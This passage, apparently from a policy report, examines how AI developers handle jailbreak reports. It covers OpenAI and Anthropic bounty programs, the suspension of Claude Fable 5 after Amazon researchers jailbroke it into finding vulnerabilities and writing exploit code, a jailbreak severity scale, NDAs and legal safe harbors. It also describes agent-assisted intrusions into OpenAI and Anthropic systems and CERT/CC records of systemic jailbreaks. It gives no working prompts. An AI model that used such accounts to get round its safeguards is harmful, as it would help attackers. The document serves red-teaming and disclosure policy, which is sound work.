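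The post says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but it also suggests that too few researchers may have known about the program or that OpenAI may have been reading its rules narrowly to save money. All three explanations would produce the same figures. The post dates the program to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly, so it is also unclear how long the six rewards took to accumulate.

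In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate bounty for security flaws. For flaws rated from medium to critical, the middle of the payment range is now, on average, over four times what it was before (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The limit for an exceptional one is still $100,000, the maximum OpenAI set in 2025, up from $20,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). Bonuses for well-written reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

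OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This is fair to people who had already reported flaws, and the bonus for a reliable demonstration should make triage quicker. But the increase doesn't cover jailbreaks, and the top payment for a security flaw is now more than three times the $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak. That ratio is weak evidence of what OpenAI considers more dangerous, because a company also sets rewards by how many people can find a flaw and what else they could do with it.

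### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic began in August 2024 with an invitation-only program on HackerOne. Experienced researchers had until August 16 to apply, and Anthropic planned to contact successful applicants in the fall, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Everyone else could email a general safety address. The program paid up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

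Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people in that program had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a model guarded by classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Nobody found one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. The classifiers also blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

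Those figures are good evidence of how hard the safeguards were to break, but much weaker evidence of how Anthropic handles reports, since they don't include the time it took to grade an entry or block a successful one. Comparing the two results also can't show whether the safeguards got weaker or stronger, because the classifiers, questions and attackers had all changed.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000, limited the program to CBRN weapons and ran it for about a week. By 2026 Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for new techniques that got its models to answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Applicants needed relevant experience and had to sign an NDA.

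In May 2025, Anthropic also put up a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, which included a test question about biological weapons. Anthropic didn't explicitly offer money for successful submissions, but it said it would contact the people who made them within seven days. This promise is hard to audit because it covers only successful reports. A reporter who had heard nothing after a week couldn't tell whether Anthropic had rejected her jailbreak or never tested it.

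### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

One jailbreak that did lead to a documented change in a model's safeguards came to public attention through the US government. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

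The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. No government agency had used export controls to restrict an AI model before. CNAS also reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, whereas Anthropic mentions only Amazon.

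Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order and found that other public models could discover the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

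Anthropic's later tests supported this view. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could check it. The government may also have had other reasons to be strict with the company. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the military use of its technology, and the company had filed two lawsuits to block the label (The Hacker News, 2026).

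Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also makes the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government testers tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 26 officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 they lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

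Anthropic can build and deploy a fix for a particular jailbreak in under three weeks, at least when the government has forced its newest models off the market. This is evidence that jailbreaks can be fixed quickly enough for reporting to be worthwhile, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic usually takes. The company hasn't said when it first heard of Amazon's finding, so outsiders can't measure the time from report to fix even in this case.

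The fix also had little to do with how dangerous Anthropic thought the jailbreak was. The company called it a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work, yet it trained a new classifier and accepted more false alarms to block it. If an independent researcher had emailed the same finding, Anthropic might have replied that the behavior was harmless, which would have been correct by its own reasoning.

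### The open program for cyber jailbreaks

On the day officials lifted the controls, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Under the program's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Submitters may also tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

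Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models, as Quartz (2026) reported, and to notifying officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak. That provides some outside check on how Anthropic handles serious reports, though the person who reported the jailbreak and the public may never learn the result.

#### The severity scale

Anthropic attributed part of the trouble over Fable 5 to the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. To fill that gap, it is developing a scale for cyber jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up scores on four criteria.

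The first is capability gain, or how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools he already has. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to find the parts that work. If the gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational.

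The second criterion is breadth. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero, and one that works on many targets or kinds of attack scores high.

The third, ease of weaponization, measures how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a great deal but require such careful prompting that few people could use it.

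The last criterion is discoverability. Scores range from zero, for a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, to the full score, for one that is already public.

Anthropic says graders might raise the total, for example, for a narrow, unreliable jailbreak that still turns up a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, or for one that becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

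Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. Before it became public in December 2021, a jailbroken model that could find it first would have given attackers a great advantage. Finding it now rates CJS-0 because every security scanner detects it, so the model no longer gives attackers any advantage.

By the same reasoning, the jailbreak Amazon found would probably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The principle is sound, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only gives him what a free tool would, although the rating would also be convenient for Anthropic, whose scale it is. Amazon is helping to write the scale.

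The moving baseline creates a problem for audits of response times. A jailbreak that is serious on the day someone reports it may be trivial six months later because other models have gained the same capabilities. A developer that leaves reports unread could then grade them honestly and find that few had mattered. To prevent this, graders would have to compare each jailbreak with the tools available on the date of the report, and the developer would have to publish that date with the grade.

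The grade also depends on the baseline. If a technique works on every leading model, each developer could give it a low grade on the grounds that attackers can already get the same help from a competitor. Anthropic avoided this problem in its June statement by comparing the jailbroken model with what competitors' models do without a jailbreak.

### Anthropic's closed and open programs compared

Anthropic now has quite different rules for two kinds of dangerous jailbreak. The terms of its CBRN program are described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave and in the Effective Altruism Forum post.

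| | CBRN program | Cyber program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Accepted applicants and invited experts | Anyone |
| What it accepts | New universal jailbreaks that answer preset biological questions | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Once the reporter and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Allowed |
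| Grading criteria | Not shown to participants | Published in draft |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and nobody had shut down a model over a biological one. The history supports this view, since in 2024 Anthropic put CBRN and cyber jailbreaks into the same invitation-only program and evidently saw no reason to treat cyber more openly.

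There is also a reasonable argument for treating biological and cyber jailbreaks differently. When a researcher publishes a software vulnerability, the software's owner can usually patch it, and the information then loses most of its value to attackers. People can't be protected against a new pathogen in the same way, so instructions for making one stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model that produced them. Cyber jailbreaks also involve skills that many defenders use every day, and those defenders benefit from knowing what the models can do.

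But that argument supports secrecy about dangerous answers, and perhaps about the exact prompts. It doesn't justify requiring a participant to get permission before saying that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that Anthropic blocked it in May. Anthropic accepts this distinction in its ordinary security bounty, where it says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly.

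### Arguments about confidentiality

The main argument for an NDA is that publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it would give attackers a working tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. A technique may also still work after the fix, in a slightly changed form or against another company's model, which is a reason to keep its details private for longer than the details of a software bug. An NDA also lets a company give vetted outsiders test questions that it wouldn't want to post online.

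None of these reasons requires indefinite silence. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the embargo lasts a few months, and the threat of publication gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Anthropic's CBRN program bars participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the program, "even resolved ones", unless the company agrees. A company that can block publication indefinitely avoids the risk of disclosure, but it also has no deadline for a fix.

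An indefinite NDA also prevents anyone outside the company from checking its work. If a grader wrongly calls a universal jailbreak partial, the participant may lose most of a $50,000 reward and can't show the evidence to an independent expert. If the company never fixes the flaw, the participant can't warn the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers have a motive to grade findings low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. A company that pays for a bounty program presumably also wants to learn about its weaknesses, which gives it a reason not to grade findings low, but outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger.

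The problem also affects other developers when the same jailbreak works on several models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic under an NDA may warn Google. A cautious participant would probably say nothing, leaving Google's users exposed to a flaw that a competitor knew about. Anthropic's cyber program avoids this by allowing participants to warn other developers.

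Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs for harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their findings in general terms after the problem was fixed or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. These terms would preserve most of the protection against attackers. They might not satisfy a company worried about lawsuits or bad publicity, since even a general statement that its model had helped with a biological weapon would make news.

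### Why bounty results say little about responsiveness

Suppose a company announces that 200 people entered its bounty and that it paid for three jailbreaks. The safeguards may be excellent, the entrants may have been poor at finding jailbreaks, or the company may have rejected 50 good reports. Readers can't tell from the announcement which of these is true, or whether anyone fixed the three flaws.

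The company chooses participants for their experience, so their reports are probably clearer and easier to reproduce than most. But the NDA deters some experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter who said the GPT-5.5 bounty matched their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who object to secrecy may also be the most likely to complain about a bad decision, and the program receives no reports from those who refuse to sign.

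The most serious omission is data on rejected reports. Meta's security bounty gave nearly 600 rewards from nearly 10,000 reports in 2024, so readers can at least tell how selective it was. The six rewards from OpenAI's safety bounty could be for most of the reports it received or a tiny fraction of them. Even a known rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because a public program attracts many worthless reports and a company might be right to reject 94% of all those it receives.

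A company could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a few more figures each year:

- how many people applied, how many it accepted and how many submitted something
- how many reports it received at each severity level, and how many it rejected for each reason, including duplicates
- the typical time from report to a human reply, to a grade and to a fix, along with the number of reports still open
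- how often each accepted jailbreak worked before the fix, and how often it worked when someone retested it later

Calculations of the average time to fix a jailbreak should include reports that are still open. If a company fixes half its reported jailbreaks within a week and leaves the other half open for a year, the average for the fixed ones alone is under a week. A better measure is the share of all valid reports fixed within set periods, such as 30 and 90 days.

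These numbers would still rest on the company's own grades. An independent expert could test those grades by regrading a random sample of rejected reports under an NDA and publishing only the totals. The sample needn't be large. If the expert checked 60 rejections and agreed with all of them, the true share of wrongful rejections would probably be below 5%, with a 95% confidence limit. If she disagreed with 15, the company's count of valid jailbreaks would be badly wrong.

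A recent case from outside the bounties shows that retests are also practical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organization's tests of OpenAI's model before its November release. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. After the report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the flaw was in a backup layer and ordinary users would not have encountered it.

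SecureBio published the dates, the behavior before and after its report, and the limits of the finding, but nothing an attacker could use. Because SecureBio had privileged access and OpenAI had a launch approaching, OpenAI probably responded faster than it would to a bounty participant.

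## Legal protection for people who test and report

People who report a jailbreak are usually admitting that they broke the developer's rules to find it. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI his screenshots of chemical weapons guidance, he also gave the company a record of what he had done with its model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests in their terms of service. Companies write such terms to deter malicious users, but can also use them to sue a researcher who only wants the flaw fixed, or to suspend their account.

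Longpre and colleagues ask for two protections for good-faith researchers, because a company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension and other restrictions, such as limits on how many requests they can send.

### The risk of a lawsuit

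In the United States, an AI developer could sue a researcher under two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

It is unclear whether either law covers jailbreaks. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their authorized access by misusing information they are entitled to see. A customer who types an unusual request into a chatbot she pays for therefore has a reasonable defense, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even if she wins.

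Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing someone for testing a model. In their closest case, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI responded by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large opponent, so this is weak evidence that it would sue someone who reported a flaw privately. But AI researchers know that software companies have used the anti-hacking law against security researchers.

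A company's promise also can't protect a researcher from prosecution. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against charging good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". Getting a chatbot to produce hate speech may not fit that definition. In some places it is a crime to generate certain content, particularly images, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments create their own safe harbors for such tests.

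### Suspended accounts

Suspension is a more immediate risk, because a company can suspend an account without going to court or giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many people lost accounts or what they had done.

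The one named case is that of Reid Southen, an artist who tested Midjourney's image generator. In January 2024 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article in *IEEE Spectrum* about what they called its "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney did not refund suspended users, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

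Southen is one of the proposal's 23 authors, so this account is not independent. Midjourney may have thought he was deliberately infringing copyright. It warned in its terms that if a user knowingly did this and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Read literally, the clause applies only to infringers, but a researcher who wants to show that a model copies protected images has to make it copy some.

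Longpre and colleagues describe suspensions that happened during research, but they don't describe a company suspending someone for sending it a report. Fear of suspension may still affect what people report. The team's informal discussions with colleagues suggest that some researchers study milder flaws to stay out of trouble, or share serious findings only with close contacts. The team acknowledges that this sample leaves out everyone who decided not to do such research. If those people were the most nervous, the discussions probably understate the problem.

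The team also checked what protection seven companies offered in March 2024.

| Company | Safe harbor | Reasons given for enforcement | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | No | Partial |
| Google | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Partial | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No |

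No company had all three, even in partial form. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted, but got no response.

### The 2024 proposal

The proposal came out on March 5, 2024, with an open letter to AI companies, and a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University summarized both. Companies would adopt the two safe harbors voluntarily and apply them to research into any flaw, including every kind of output that their terms prohibit. In return, researchers would have to obey the law and the company's disclosure rules, including any embargo. They would also have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business.

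*Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), published in July, omits the word "indemnifying", which the March version had used about safety research. Indemnifying a researcher would normally mean covering her losses if someone else sued her. A promise not to sue costs a company less, but it leaves the researcher to deal with claims by anyone else.

A researcher's legal protection depends largely on who decides whether she acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A researcher relying on such a clause couldn't know in advance whether it protected her, and the company would be judging someone who might have embarrassed it. Under the proposal, a court would make the final decision. If the company sued, the researcher would have to show the court that she had followed the rules.

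A court would be too slow to help with a suspended account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, decide who gets protected access. Each institution would vouch for its own people and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in a similar arrangement for its social media data.

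A company that wants to keep control of access could use registration and appeals instead. The authors sketch how this might work:

1. Before testing, the researcher registers her name, institution, access key and timetable, along with the prohibited topics she plans to study.
2. If the company's systems flag her account, staff look for a registration. They can suspend the account if they don't find one.
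3. If they do, they check that she belongs to a recognized institution, that her activity matches her plan, and that she hasn't published flaws without notice.
4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account but must explain why to her institution or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get a decision within a set period, such as 30 days.

This would help a university laboratory much more than an independent researcher. Southen would not have qualified unless a recognized institution had sponsored him.

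### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also tried to reduce the legal risk without the companies' help. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from Section 1201, and security researchers already have an exemption. In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new one to cover research into bias in generative AI.

The Librarian rejected the request in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from Section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. A company can close a researcher's account whether or not the researcher has broken copyright law.

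The decision left researchers without the certainty they had asked for, though the office's view that Section 1201 wasn't their main obstacle is mildly reassuring. The office's reasoning also supports the case for safe harbors, since companies can relax their own terms without waiting for a change in the law. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Safe harbor clauses in current policies

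In January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor beyond security research to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to full legal protection, but they found its scope ambiguous. Someone without a university post might wonder, for example, whether her safety research counts as academic. Cohere allowed attacks on its models if testers immediately reported any prohibited output, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue.

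Companies can also adopt standard wording from a bounty platform. A company that adopts HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, promises not to sue over good-faith security research and waives any of its terms of service that conflict with that research. The waiver could help a researcher fight a suspension, whereas CISA's sample wording would not. But the clause defines research in much the same way as the Justice Department does, so it might not cover someone who reports biased or dangerous answers. HackerOne added a version for AI research in January 2026. Both versions protect a researcher only if the company she is testing has adopted them.

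In the Edinburgh survey of 264 AI vendors, 67% of policies that mentioned AI flaws had a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of other policies. That is about 54 vendors, or one in five of the sample. Even a safe harbor clause in a policy that mentions AI may not cover jailbreaks, because some companies mention jailbreaks only to exclude them.

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to the company's bounty page for the rules. *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, by Programmer DD, summarizes the original 2023 rules. Testers had to stay within the listed systems and use only their own accounts. If a flaw exposed someone else's data, they had to stop, report it and delete any copies. Anyone who tried to extort OpenAI lost safe harbor protection.

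### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron, a company that sells security tools, went much further than those rules seem to allow. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how three Hacktron researchers used Anthropic's Claude to exploit a flaw in the software that runs OpenAI's community forum. A separate flaw in OpenAI's login system then gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account could reach the company's internal code. They got from the first flaw to the code in less than 72 hours.

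The researchers avoided looking at sensitive information. They used the employee's account to propose a harmless change to an internal code repository to prove that they had got in. OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* also describes the company's response as prompt.

On a strict reading of the 2023 rules, the researchers should have stopped as soon as they could enter someone else's account. OpenAI may have changed the rules since then or given them permission, and it doesn't appear to have complained publicly. Hacktron also had a good reason to continue, because vendors often reject reports that don't demonstrate impact, and OpenAI might have taken the login flaw less seriously if nobody had shown that it led to the company's code. It can be hard for researchers to prove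 that a flaw is serious without breaking the rules on how far they may go.

The payment shows that OpenAI considered the report valid, but other researchers can't tell from it whether they may use an employee's account, or what would happen if they opened the wrong file by accident. OpenAI could answer both questions by publishing the limits it applied in this case.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Anthropic responded much less warmly to Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency. On October 26, 2026, Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software that Anthropic uses for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral said they had reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.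 Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's disclosure program, which authorizes outsiders to test its systems.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but accused Cathedral of not following all the program's rules. It also said Cathedral hadn't disclosed everything it did inside the systems and had exaggerated its findings' importance for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good security research practice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives both sides' accounts, drawing on reporting by *The Washington Post*.

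It is unclear which rule Cathedral allegedly broke. The outside software may be part of the disagreement, since Anthropic told reporters that Cathedral turned to it only after trying for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failing. Anthropic can authorize tests of its own systems, but it can't waive its suppliers' rights. Cathedral could answer that real attackers don't care who owns the software, and that the salary details belonged to Anthropic wherever it kept them.

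Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His view doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Anthropic did act quickly. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed the fix. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. A company can evidently repair a flaw promptly and still treat the person who found it as a rule-breaker, which a study of response times would miss.

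An independent reviewer could probably determine whether Cathedral disclosed all its activity by comparing the two companies' logs. Under a clause like the one Anthropic had in 2024, the company alone would decide. Such disputes may become more common as researchers use AI agents, which can take many actions in a few hours. Researchers will need complete records of those actions to show that they stayed within the rules.

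These two cases don't reliably show which company treats researchers better, because Hacktron left a harmless mark in a code repository, while Cathedral's agents reached employees' pay information and private messages. Both cases also involve break-ins to computer systems, the kind of research safe harbors have traditionally covered, and people who report jailbreaks have less protection.

### Objections to wider protection

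A wider safe harbor might give attackers an excuse, since anyone caught extracting weapons advice could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person had done, so an attacker who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules wouldn't qualify. They add that strict terms mainly deter honest people, who then avoid studying the flaws that attackers exploit.

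This reply works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the evidence, but less well for suspensions. A company that leaves a suspicious account open while it checks the owner's story may give an attacker more attempts, and it can't take back dangerous instructions once the model has produced them. For the most dangerous topics, it would be reasonable to protect only people who register beforehand. The company could also keep blocking harmful answers without closing the researcher's account.

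Companies would also find it hard to tell which users are really researchers. Suppose a developer's systems flag 10,000 accounts in a month and 20 of them belong to researchers. If staff read the chats and correctly judged 99% of the other users, they would still mistake about 100 people for researchers, five times the number of real ones. Registration makes the problem much smaller, because staff need to consider only the few flagged accounts that are registered and can call the institution named in the registration. An attacker might still use a stolen identity, and someone at a reputable university could have bad intentions.

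Some companies prefer access programs, in which they choose the researchers and may give them free credits or deeper access to a model. Longpre and colleagues welcome these programs but consider them a poor substitute for a safe harbor, because the company selects its own critics and some programs never tell applicants they were rejected. They also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get in. A company could reduce this favoritism by publishing its criteria and answering every applicant by a deadline. But it would still know who was testing its models and might handle their reports more carefully than other people's.

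The paper acknowledges that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. A company could start with the legal safe harbor by promising not to sue good-faith researchers. It would give up very little protection against misuse because it could still suspend accounts.

### Whether existing clauses cover an auditor

Someone who submits reports to measure a company's response is in a weaker legal position than most researchers. The risk comes from producing the jailbreak, testing it again after the company has had time to fix it, and publishing the results. Emailing the report is unlikely to get her into legal trouble. She may break another rule if she opens a second account for the later tests to rule out the effect of restrictions on the first.

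Safe harbor clauses generally protect people who look for flaws, but an auditor may already know about the flaw and be more interested in how staff handle the report. If she reports a real flaw and wants the company to fix it, she can fairly argue that her work promotes security. But the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research covers access "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction, and a company could say that timing its replies is a different purpose. An invented flaw would be much harder to defend, since the company would have nothing to fix and the auditor would have deceived its staff.

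OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. These are among the safest flaws an auditor could report, but they may fall outside the company's legal protection as well as its rewards. A report clearly in scope would have to show a real danger, which makes it riskier to produce and send.

Confidentiality rules could also prevent the auditor from publishing what she learned. OpenAI asks people not to publicize a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and then agrees on a timetable for disclosure with them. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's original bounty required testers to keep the details confidential until the company authorized their release. OpenAI also requires people who send encrypted incident reports to share the information unconditionally, so an auditor couldn't demand permission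 to publish the company's reply as a condition of reporting a flaw.

*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) shows how little a reporter may be allowed to reveal. Uzonyi reported a flaw through Bugcrowd, and OpenAI gave it the top priority rating and paid him $2,000. In a July draft, he wrote that he was permitted to say publicly only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". The draft has since appeared on Bugcrowd's website, so OpenAI may have approved it later. Like the NDA in OpenAI's biology bounties, such a restriction would keep an auditor from publishing reply dates and grades.

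Even the 2024 proposal might not protect her, because it covers research into flaws in AI systems, not research into whether companies read the reports they receive. Registering with the company would help protect her account but would also warn the company about the audit. A university could hold the registration instead and reveal it only if the company flagged her account. For this to work, companies would have to agree beforehand to protect people who study their responses by reporting genuine flaws.

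## Reporting to coordinators and governments

An auditor can avoid many of these legal problems by studying reports that other people have sent. A coordinator such as CERT/CC knows when it told each developer about a flaw, and can record when the developer replied and what the developer changed. If the coordinator publishes those dates, outsiders can compare developers without sending test reports.

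### CERT/CC's public records

CERT/CC has already published partial records for a few jailbreaks. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two that worked on most leading chatbots. CERT/CC published it on April 25, 2025, with the date on which it had notified each of seven companies.

| Company | Told in 2025 | Days until publication | Statement in the company's entry |
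|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Google | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Mistral | March 6 | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

Elsewhere in the same document, CERT/CC writes that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it doesn't name them. The document therefore doesn't establish that six of the seven companies ignored CERT/CC. DeepSeek's entry is also hard to interpret. The company replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. Its entry for the first jailbreak reads "Not Affected", although CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked.

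An earlier case confirms that a company may have acted even if its entry is blank. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on December 16, 2024, the center told OpenAI about a jailbreak, and it published 45 days later. OpenAI's entry contains no statement, but the main text quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that the company had mitigated the problem. An auditor who counted only the entries would have recorded no response from OpenAI.

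CERT/CC could make these records much more useful by adding the date of each company's first reply, the date the company changed its model, and the result of a retest. The retest should be feasible, since CERT/CC itself reproduced the OpenAI jailbreak.

The center's deadline also makes it easier to notice when a developer doesn't respond. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn companies that build on the vendor's product, and then publishes, so a developer can't keep a case out of the public record just by failing to answer.

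CERT/CC may decline a case because of its scope or severity, or because the center has little to add, and it doesn't publish every report it receives. An auditor would need to know how many jailbreak reports CERT/CC turned down. Companies may also respond to CERT/CC more readily than to a stranger, so its records probably overstate how responsive developers usually are.

### The 2024 DEF CON exercise

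Publishing records takes little work compared with judging the reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 200 flaw reports. The exercise tested a proposal in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) for a process to disclose AI flaws that go beyond security vulnerabilities.

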